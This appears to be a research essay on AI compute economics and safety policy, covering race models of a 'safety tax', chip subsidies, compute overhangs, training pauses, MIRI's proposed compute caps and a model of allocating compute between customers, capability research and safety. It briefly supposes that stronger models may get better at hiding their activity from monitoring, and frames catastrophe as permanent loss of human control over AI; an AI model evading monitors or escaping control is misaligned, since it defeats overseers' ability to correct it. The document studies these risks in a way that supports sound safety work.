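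Her doubt about "good enough" looks justified. Google's first Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders used roughly $150,000 of compute in 2024. If computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same work would have cost 16 times as much in 2014, or $2.4 million, which few safety researchers could have afforded.

They also had no Gemma 2 to study, because training it would have been too expensive. Cheap hardware helps safety partly by letting people examine risks that it helped create. The reply is therefore more convincing to someone who expects companies to build powerful models whatever chips cost.

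### How much progress comes from compute?

The hardware argument also depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute rather than from better algorithms. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* says that progress in chips has driven improvements in AI performance for years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

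Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth. According to Epoch AI, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, while the world's stock of AI compute recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The remaining factor of two came mostly from buyers spending more. Supply can grow even while prices rise, as H100 rental prices did between October 2025 and March 2026.

An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result is worth as much to a developer as halving the price of chips. If the compute needed halves every eight months, better algorithms let a fixed budget achieve about 2.8 times as much each year, compared with 1.3 times for better chips. So falling chip prices are probably not the main reason developers can do more with their money.

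These shares are only rough guides. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms is due to compute. The shares also vary between tasks, as Davidson and colleagues' very uneven estimates for RLHF suggest.

### A model of developers buying compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers who buy compute and split it between safety and performance. If a developer puts Xₚ into performance and Xₛ into safety, it gets:

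performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β are the returns to extra compute. With β = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. θ measures how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer devotes more compute to it. A negative θ would mean better systems are easier to make safe.

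Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 19, the odds are 19 to 1, which is a 95% chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance that nobody does is:

σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂) × …

In the other version, only the winner of the race can cause one. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. With two developers, one that performs three times as well as its rival wins 75% of the time. Its expected payoff is:

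payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ)

The prize is worth 1, d is what the developer loses in a disaster, and r is the price of compute. Each developer chooses the split best for itself, given what the others do. Developers in this model care about safety only because they would lose money or the prize in a disaster.

Combining the first two formulas shows what happens to safety when a developer buys more compute:

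s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If Xₛ and Xₚ both grow by a factor of c, safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it. The model is too complicated to prove much about directly, so they tested this and their other claims by solving it for many sets of parameter values.

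For example, suppose the next model uses ten times as much compute for performance. Cheaper compute helps if keeping the model equally safe takes less than ten times as much safety compute, and does harm if it takes more.

### Two worked cases

Take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5 and d = 1, so the threshold for θ is 1. Each wins half the time. Finding the point where neither could gain by changing its spending gives:

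spending on safety = σ × α × 1.5 / (1 + s)

spending on performance = σ × β × (0.25 − 1.5 × θ / (1 + s))

The 1.5 is what each developer has at stake, half a prize plus the cost of a disaster. The 0.25 comes from the better chance of winning that extra performance brings, and the term after it is the extra danger. If A is such that each developer starts with a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, cutting the price of compute to a quarter has these effects:

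| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster before the cut | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster after the cut | 8% | 12% |
| Growth in safety compute | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Growth in performance compute | 4.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Safety's share of compute before the cut | 26% | 43% |
| Safety's share of compute after the cut | 21% | 57% |

Developers become safer when θ = 0.5, even though they give safety a smaller share of their compute, and more dangerous when θ = 2, even though they give it a larger share. A company's safety share is therefore a poor indicator of whether its risk is rising or falling, even when everyone agrees on what counts as safety.

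Risk also changes fairly little for such a large price cut, because developers respond to it. When θ is 2 and the danger grows, they hold back on performance to protect themselves. If they had instead bought four times as much of everything, the chance of disaster would have risen to 18%.

### Subsidising one developer

A government or a cloud company can also lower the price for a single developer. Jensen and colleagues point out that cloud companies already have special arrangements with particular AI companies. Continuing the example with θ = 2, a subsidy for one of the two developers has these effects:

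| Price the subsidised developer pays, compared with its rival | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 9.8% |
| 29% | 60% | 10.3% |
| 6% | 70% | 9.8% |
| 0.7% | 80% | 8.1% |

A moderate subsidy slightly raises the chance of disaster, for the same reason as a general price cut: the developer that receives it can buy more performance, which in this example increases the danger more than extra safety compute can reduce it. A huge subsidy leaves the rival little chance of winning, so the subsidized developer can worry less about the race and use its cheap compute for safety. In the model, a big enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero.

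In this example, though, the leader has to pay less than a hundredth of its rival's price before the chance of disaster falls to about 8%. Different parameter values would change these numbers, but few real subsidies are nearly that large. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, whereas a company that earns more from a better system would keep spending on performance even without a serious rival. The model ignores any danger from giving one company so much power.

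If a subsidy can't be decisive, it matters who receives it. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the price of compute for one of two developers, when one was twice as productive as the other at improving performance. When θ was moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer gave the safest result because it took some pressure off the leader. Subsidising the less productive one narrowed the gap between them, which encouraged both to cut corners. At higher values of θ, subsidising neither was best.

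When θ was low, the best choice depended on who could cause a disaster. If both the leader and the laggard could, helping the leader was worse, because a laggard that falls further behind has more reason to neglect safety.

### Helping the more careful developer

It seems obvious that a subsidy should go to whichever developer takes safety more seriously, but that can backfire. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 10% chance, for a combined risk of 11.8%. The percentages here are made up:

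- A subsidy for the careful developer lowers its risk to 1%, but the careless one cuts corners to catch up and its risk rises to 13%. The combined risk is 13.9%.
- A subsidy for the careless developer lets it relax a little, so its risk falls to 7%. The careful one is under more pressure, but it won't compromise much, and its risk rises only to 3%. The combined risk is 9.8%.

Jensen and colleagues often find this pattern when the careful developer is the one that expects a disaster to be worse. In one of their examples, one developer expected a disaster to be twice as bad as the other did, and subsidising the less worried developer was safer at every value of θ they show. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the more worried developer was safer at high values of θ.

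A developer can also be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the careful developer. If the two disagree only moderately, helping the rival can be safer. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the careful one may not be best even when the disagreement is extreme.

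This might not hold for a developer that cared about safety for its own sake. It might spend the whole subsidy on safety, so its rival would have no gain in capabilities to match.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a co-author's summary of a paper, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to make AI safer. It favours discounts that depend on what a developer does, such as passing a safety audit.

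### What evidence bears on θ?

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They mention a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues as a possible case of cheap compute improving safety. It found that helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways as they got larger. But giving harmless answers in a chat is very different from avoiding a catastrophe, and the study compared models by size rather than compute.

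The evidence differs by safety method. Filtering dangerous text out of training data looks promising as models grow, because the compute it needs grows only with the amount of text. The 100-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would need ten thousand times the training compute of the 1-billion-parameter one, but only a hundred times the filtering compute. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better on larger models.

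If OpenAI's monitoring keeps needing about 20% of the inference compute it covers, the compute needed for monitoring will grow at the same rate as the compute being monitored. If stronger models get better at hiding what they are doing, that percentage may have to rise.

Sparse autoencoders look less favourable, because larger models seem to need larger autoencoders, and the compute needed to train an autoencoder grows faster than its size. A method that needs less compute, such as the Jacobian lens, could change that.

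Even the sign of θ may depend on the problem, since Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models did better on some safety benchmarks and worse on others. These results can't give a value for θ, because the developers of the newer models may also have spent more on safety.

θ might also change over time. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that engineers can solve once from problems that keep growing with the technology. Fire-resistant materials, for example, still work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind, while computer security needs continual work because each new system gives attackers new openings. Many technologies have some problems of each kind, so the share of resources that safety needs may peak and then settle at a lower level. For AI, *Safety tax functions* predicts that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent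 than people.

This fits the model. While the share that safety needs is rising, safety costs are growing faster than performance spending, so θ is above α/β. Once the share starts to fall, θ is below α/β. If the claim about the peak is right, cheaper compute would be harmful during the approach to superhuman AI and helpful afterwards, when developers need the help less.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests that developers might keep the cost down by reserving expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If such an agent takes ten times the usual compute and handles 1% of the work, total compute rises by only 9%. But if more capable systems take on riskier work and its share grows to 10%, total compute rises by 90%. The plan also requires developers to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

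### What if developers share safety knowledge?

In the model, each developer benefits only from its own safety compute, but real companies publish some of their safety research, and rivals can use it. If the two developers shared everything they learned about safety, each would benefit from their combined safety compute. In the example with θ = 2 and the original price, this would lower the chance of disaster from 9.8% to 8.7%.

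It would have fallen to 7% if the developers had kept spending as before. Instead, each spends about 10% less on safety and 18% more on performance, because the shared knowledge makes racing less dangerous. Sharing also doesn't change the threshold for θ. If both developers buy c times as much of everything, safety still changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so cheaper compute still reduces safety when θ is 2.

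Sharing could matter more for subsidies. A careful developer that publishes its methods makes its rival safer too, which might outweigh the rival's temptation to cut corners. This works only for knowledge, because rivals still have to pay for the chips to run a better monitoring method after it is published.

Some shared safety knowledge also improves performance, as RLHF did, so in the model it raises B as well as A. If B rises equally for everyone, nobody's chance of winning changes, but every developer has a more powerful system, which is harder to make safe if θ is positive. The same is true of any capability algorithm that spreads through the industry. Cheaper chips at least give developers the option of spending more on safety, whereas a better capability algorithm directly improves only performance.

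The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, so it can't be used to test Bostrom's worry that cheap hardware brings in small and careless projects. If two developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the combined risk is about 10%. Adding a third developer with the same chance would raise the risk to 14%, while adding one with an 80% chance instead would raise it to 28%. Cheaper compute could therefore increase the danger even if it made every existing developer safer.

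## Would slowing the growth of compute give safety research more time?

Governments or companies could slow AI development by pausing large training runs, making fewer chips, or both. A pause in training gives safety researchers time with the models they already have, but if factories keep making chips, developers can make a sudden jump when training resumes. Slowing chip production avoids the jump but also slows the growth of safety teams' own compute.

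### Two kinds of compute overhang

A compute overhang, the surplus of compute that Bostrom worried about, can build up during a pause in training while factories keep making chips. It can also appear without a pause, if someone discovers a much better algorithm when the chips are already in place. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for this second case, in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful systems as soon as the first one exists.

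Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg summarised their argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware limits progress, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the compute its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for new chips. If researchers lack ideas instead, chips will keep improving while they look for the missing insight. Once they find it, developers can run many copies at once, and progress could be very sudden.

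Like Bostrom, Sandberg worried about a sudden change. He also thought it would give developers a strong incentive to cut corners to be first. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to.

Part of this argument doesn't fit language models well, because training one takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in three months. Inference takes a third as much compute per token, so the same chips could process 60 trillion tokens over the next three months. A copy working nonstop at 20 tokens per second would process about 156 million tokens in that time. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of their training speed, they could support nearly 40,000 copies. A developer that built human-level AI this way would therefore be able to put many copies to work even if the AI arrived early,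 though it could run many more if the AI arrived late.

### How much compute a pause leaves behind

Suppose the compute available for training doubles every six months, and the largest possible training run today takes 1 unit.

| Largest possible training run | Today | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 12-month pause in training only | none | 4 | 16 |
| 12-month halt in chip production | 1 | 1 | 4 |

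If developers pause training while chip production continues, they end the pause with four times the compute they had at the start and can return to the old path in one step. They may never train the 2-unit models that safety researchers would otherwise have studied. A halt in chip production leaves developers with no extra compute, apart from chips already on their way to buyers, and delays every later model by a year.

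The compute used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, by 2.6 times in the most recent year. At that rate, the stock would be 2.6 times as large after a 12-month pause, and about 12% larger after Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run.

If researchers also kept improving algorithms during the pause at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, each operation would achieve about 2.8 times as much after a year. Four times the compute would then achieve about 11 times as much as the original amount did at the start of the pause.

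One advantage of pausing only training is that it would free chips to run existing models, so safety teams could do far more tests on them during the pause. A halt in chip production wouldn't give those teams any extra chips.

### Altman's argument for moving early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay by Sam Altman, argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give people and institutions time to adapt. It describes AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and for the "takeoff", the step from AGI to much more powerful systems, to be slow. He thought an early start would make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less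 of a compute overhang".

One commenter found this confusing because, if AGI came very soon, companies wouldn't yet have built the largest systems they could afford, so there would be plenty of room for a jump. Another replied that Altman probably meant a long delay. After ten years without work on AGI, chips might be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

The disagreement is partly about what developers do during the ten years. If they keep training larger models, they use better chips as they arrive, but if they stop and restart ten years later, they can take advantage of all the improvements at once. Altman's argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against slow, steady progress. Some overhang exists even without a halt, because a final training run uses only part of a company's research compute. A developer could make its largest run several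 times bigger by cancelling experiments.

Altman has also sought investment in chip manufacturing. The post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that this conflicts with his safety argument. A commenter on the earlier post asked why anyone who was worried about an overhang would speed up the development of AI chips, and suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do.

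Altman could answer that extra chips don't create an overhang if developers use them immediately. But in Sandberg's account, the supply of new chips limits progress after an early AGI, so more chip factories would speed up the takeoff that Altman says should be slow. The case for avoiding an overhang is therefore also a case against expanding chip production, though this objection doesn't show that a pause would be safer.

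### Would the catch-up be sudden?

A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that banning large training runs inevitably leads to rapid growth when the ban ends, because chips keep getting cheaper during the ban. He thought this catch-up period would be the most dangerous.

But AI developers pay for much of the growth in chip production, and they might order fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. If orders fell by half in the example, the stock would grow to 2.5 units during the pause rather than 4. Developers would be more likely to cut orders in a long or open-ended pause. If they knew that training would resume in a year, they would want chips ready by then. In a shortage like the one in 2026, other buyers might take the chips developers gave up.

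Developers might also catch up gradually, especially if a rule required it. Altman writes in his essay that it may at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Suppose such an agreement took effect after the pause and let the largest run double only every six months. Developers would take another year to get from 1 unit to 4, however many chips they had, so the pause would delay every later model by a full year. But companies would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, because they would own far more compute than they were allowed to use for training.

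If the catch-up after a pause is fast, the pause gives researchers more time with today's models but less with slightly more capable ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so this could be a bad trade. It acknowledges that a longer wait for AGI might still improve safety more than a slower takeoff.

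To compare them, say that a month of safety research on the models between 1 and 4 units is worth 1, and a month on today's models is worth v. Without a pause, researchers get 12 months with the intermediate models. With a 12-month pause and a catch-up that lasts c months, they get 12v + c. The pause is better for safety research if:

v > 1 − c/12

Time with today's models has to be worth at least three-quarters as much as time with the next ones if the catch-up takes three months, but only a quarter as much if it takes nine.

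The value of v depends on the problem. It could be close to 1 for data poisoning, where experiments on small models gave nearly the same result as those on larger ones, and much lower for evaluation awareness, where the trend differed between model families. Work that depends little on the model, such as protecting parameters from theft or writing regulations, benefits from almost any delay.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

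The growth of compute could also slow without a ban, because of its cost or because new data centers take too long to build. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how this would affect METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for software tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

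In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. With growth counted in doublings per year, their estimates give:

growth in time horizon ≈ 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If each year compute doubles twice and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient (1.8 doublings), the time horizon doubles 1.7 times a year, or every seven months. This matches METR's trend because the researchers calculated the 3.5 figure from that trend.

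They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute limits those experiments. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, and the time horizon then doubles only every 14 months.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family used nearly the same algorithms at every size. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though the gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

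They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. METR has since measured faster growth in time horizons, so these dates may be too late.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles twice a year for two years and then once a year. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away is a year late, and one ten doublings away is three years late. If the returns to compute are also shrinking, as results from the largest models tentatively suggested, the delays get longer, and the forecast delay for week-long tasks rises from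 two years to seven.

The forecast assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion. When the researchers added human labour to the model, halving compute growth still slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%. But if AI agents could replace much of the compute used in experiments, a shortage of chips might cause little delay. Whitfill's other study, with Wu, gave conflicting estimates of whether agents could do this.

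A slowdown would also affect safety teams that need many chips. Suppose a dangerous capability appears when compute reaches 16 times today's level, and a company's safety team has 30,000 chips today, an allocation that grows as fast as compute overall.

| Time until | Compute quadruples each year | Compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous capability appears | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
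| The team finishes a project that needs 300,000 chip-years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| The team finishes a project that needs 3 million chip-years | 3.6 years | 6.1 years |

With slower growth, the team finishes the smaller project a year before the danger arrives instead of barely in time. The larger project is late in both cases, but slower growth makes it about 2.1 years late instead of 1.6. So a slowdown can help safety research that needs a lot of compute, but it can put a project that was already going to be very late even further behind.

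### The caps in MIRI's proposed agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) propose a halt that could last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until researchers knew how to do it safely.

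The main rules cap the compute in a training run. The last column gives the largest model a developer could train at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute in a new training run | Rule | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | 9 billion parameters |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | 91 billion parameters |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | none |

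Developers could keep using models from before the agreement, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. Many existing models took more compute to train than the upper cap allows, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

To enforce the caps, governments would find existing AI chips and put any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small cluster at home or in a university could not easily get around the caps.

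Chip factories could keep working as long as the coalition tracked what they made. Continued production could create the kind of overhang Altman warned about. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass the upper cap in under three hours. At the same speed, they could complete a run a hundred times the cap in about 12 days. The agreement therefore lets the United States and China limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

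The proposal also restricts research on better training algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, in just over four years anyone could match a run at today's upper cap with less than 10²² FLOP and without approval. A single breakthrough could have a similar effect without warning, as in Shulman and Sandberg's argument.

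### Which safety experiments would the caps allow?

The agreement doesn't list the alignment or interpretability experiments it would permit, but the caps settle many cases.

| Experiment | Largest single run | Under the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model (Schreiber and Goldstein's settings) | 1.3×10¹⁷ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training one Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,072 features | 4.5×10¹⁹ FLOP | No approval needed |
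| Training Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model | 3.9×10²⁰ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter model for the data-poisoning study | 2×10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models | 3.1×10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| Extending the data-poisoning study to 100 billion parameters | 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without an exemption |

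Researchers could also keep testing existing models and studying their activations, because the caps apply only to training. Experiments that use more than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. The coalition's technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the caps, including the upper one, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

To get approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, researchers would have to hand over their code, give inspectors access to their training data, and use only techniques on an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtering method would probably need to be on that list. The ban on algorithm research could also stop safety work that advances capabilities too. Officials might well have restricted RLHF, for example, if the agreement had existed in 2017.

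Other proposals would leave more room for experiments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Of the four that set specific caps, three would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so all the experiments in the table could go ahead, though some might need a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could work by restricting the supply of chips or by controlling how large clusters operate. Only restricting supply would keep chips from piling up during the pause.

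A low cap would prevent anyone from studying more capable models. Anthropic worries most about failures that appear only near human ability, and under MIRI's agreement researchers could look for them only in models that already existed. Scher and colleagues accept this limit because they think the failures of a more capable model might be impossible to recover from. They also doubt that early AGI systems could solve alignment quickly, or that people could trust them to try.

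They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers would have to build that record mostly by studying models that fall below the caps or predate the agreement, and then decide how far the results apply to systems nobody has built.

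## Should compute for safety come from customers or from capability research?

A government could also help safety research without stopping anything, by making companies devote a larger share of their chips to it. Taking those chips from customers would reduce how much people can use current models, while taking them from capability research would delay better ones. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in a working paper from November 2026. In the paper's main case, the chips for a modest increase in safety compute should come from customers, provided customers can later use the chips that capability research no longer needs. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well. Plausible changes to the assumptions reverse either conclusion.

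### Three uses of compute

The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. During this period, one company divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

At "full speed", the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the period lasts 18 months. The company's total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at this rate:

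growth in capability = φ × √(x × K)

Here φ is how productive researchers are with the current model, and it rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

If the company halves its research share, the pace at any given date and capability falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it would have been. Without growth in compute, the 18-month period would last 18 × √2 = 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months.

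With growth, the delay is shorter. √K doubles every 12 months, so the research done in 18 months at full speed is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83. At half the share, the company has to continue until:

2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2 = 2.59

This gives t = 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months, because the slower company does more of its work in later months, when it has more chips.

### How safety knowledge reduces the danger

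The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which makes this less likely:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

The first 0.5 is what the company learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The rest grows with safety's share of compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

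The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, if none has happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × growth in capability) × e^(−S)

The term h is the risk of having a model of a given capability around for another month, during which someone could misuse it or it could act against its developers' intentions. The term k is the risk of the training that produces a stronger model, however long the training lasts. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. That takes eight months at a 5% safety share and just under six at 14.8%.

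If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.39, which makes the chance 75%. Slower research lowers H by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but raises it by exposing people to the danger at each level for more months.

### What the regulator can give up

A regulator chooses the shares that make H as small as possible, within two limits. The first is on what customers lose. The value of the services they receive at any moment is:

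value = √(quality × i × K)

Quality rises tenfold as models improve, and the regulator discounts later services by 3% a year. One limit is that customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff. The other is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the company.

If capability research keeps its 50% of compute and customers get a constant share i, customers lose a fraction 1 − √(i / 0.45) of their services. A loss of 11.5% corresponds to i = 35.2%, which leaves 14.8% of compute for safety. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57.7%, and no model is delayed.

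### When customers should pay

Starting from that allocation, the regulator could move one more percentage point of compute into safety. Taking it from capability research delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers keep learning during the delay, so taking the point from capability research reduces H by 25% more than taking it from customers would.

But customers also lose from the delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research is using. In the model, capability research stops at the end of the takeoff period, which frees its half of the compute. Customers lose much more from each day of delay if they can use all of that compute, which would raise their share from 45% to 95%, than if they can use none of it.

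| One more percentage point for safety | Customers pay | Research pays, and customers can use the freed chips | Research pays, and they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in H | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in H per unit lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The threshold between the two answers depends on how much the value of customers' services would jump at completion. If c is their share of compute afterwards, the jump is √(c / i) − 1. Capability research is the cheaper source when the jump is below 34.3%, which means:

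c < 35.2% × 1.343² = 63.5%

Compute for safety should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once capability research ends. Otherwise, some of it should come from capability research. A company could fall below that threshold if its leased equipment is unsuitable, a risk Anthropic has warned about.

In the model, a slow handover of the freed chips increases the loss from delay. If customers take two years after the research ends to absorb the chips, finishing a month earlier brings every step of that expansion forward by a month. A slow handover reduces the loss only if customers' ability to use chips grows over time regardless of when the research ends.

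### Why safety compute is worth more early

The regulator can do better by changing the shares of compute over time. Each policy below takes at most the same 11.5% from customers and keeps capability research at 50%, so it doesn't delay that research.

| Policy | Safety's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
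| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Knowledge gained early protects people from nearly all of the danger, most of which has passed by the last month. The company also has fewer chips and weaker models early on, so customers lose less when it gives safety research a given share of its compute.

"Early" covers most of the takeoff period. Progress is slow at first, and by the paper's formulas the two-stage policy switches only at about month 12. Capability reaches its halfway point around month 15, and at full speed, three-quarters of the hazard comes after that. Safety researchers therefore have more than a year to prepare for three very dangerous months.

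The advantage of starting early relies partly on the assumption, in Gan's main case, that learning depends on safety's share of the chips rather than on their number. Researchers would then learn as much from 10% of the compute in month 1 as in month 18, when there are eight times as many chips. This is questionable because some experiments, such as training a series of models, need a certain number of chips whatever the share. Gan also considers a version in which learning grows with the square root of total compute. In that version, the growth in compute no longer favours early safety work, though the other reasons for starting early still apply.

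Knowledge gained early also has to remain useful. If it loses half of its protective effect by the end of the period, the chance of catastrophe is 87% at full speed and still 77% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. Some loss seems likely, because researchers disagree about whether signs of evaluation awareness in small models carry over to larger ones.

With the best timing, letting the regulator also cut capability research makes little difference. At this budget, it lowers the risk by at most another 0.91 percentage points.

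### What reverses the answer

| Change to the main case | Threshold | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| The pace of research responds less to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Research |
| The pace is proportional to research compute | 41.1% | Customers |
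| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services | 106.5% | Research |

Where the table lists one source, the answer is the same whether or not customers can use the freed chips. Customers' share can't exceed 95%, because 5% stays with safety, so the compute should come from capability research whenever the threshold is above 95%. Any takeoff period from 9 to 36 months gives the same answer as the main case.

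Capability research is a good source of compute for safety when losing that compute barely slows it down. That could be true if AI agents can make up for missing experiments, but estimates of the elasticity of substitution conflict on whether they can. It is also true when research has so much compute that one more percentage point makes little difference. Research becomes a better source than customers when it has more than 64% of the compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that it should get compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. Not all of that 73% was research, though, so research's share could be below 64%.

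Taking more compute for safety also strengthens the case for taking it from capability research, because each chip is worth more to customers when they have fewer left. Once customers have given up about 30% of their services, taking chips from research loses less value, even if customers could use all the freed chips.

The most important assumption may be the square root in the value of services. It implies that a 1% price rise would reduce customers' use by 2%. Gan cites estimates for language models in which use falls by only slightly more than 1%, which would mean that customers value their remaining chips much more as they lose them. With a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240%, and exponents closer to those estimates push it far higher. The estimates describe short-run behaviour, and customers may respond more strongly given time. Even so, the evidence favours taking compute from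 capability research more than the main case suggests.

### When safety work also speeds up capability

The regulator may have to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 versions of the technology and looks for one constant allocation that does reasonably well in all of them. In the ten versions without capability spillover, not knowing the technology raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. With spillover, it can raise risk by up to 5.9 points.

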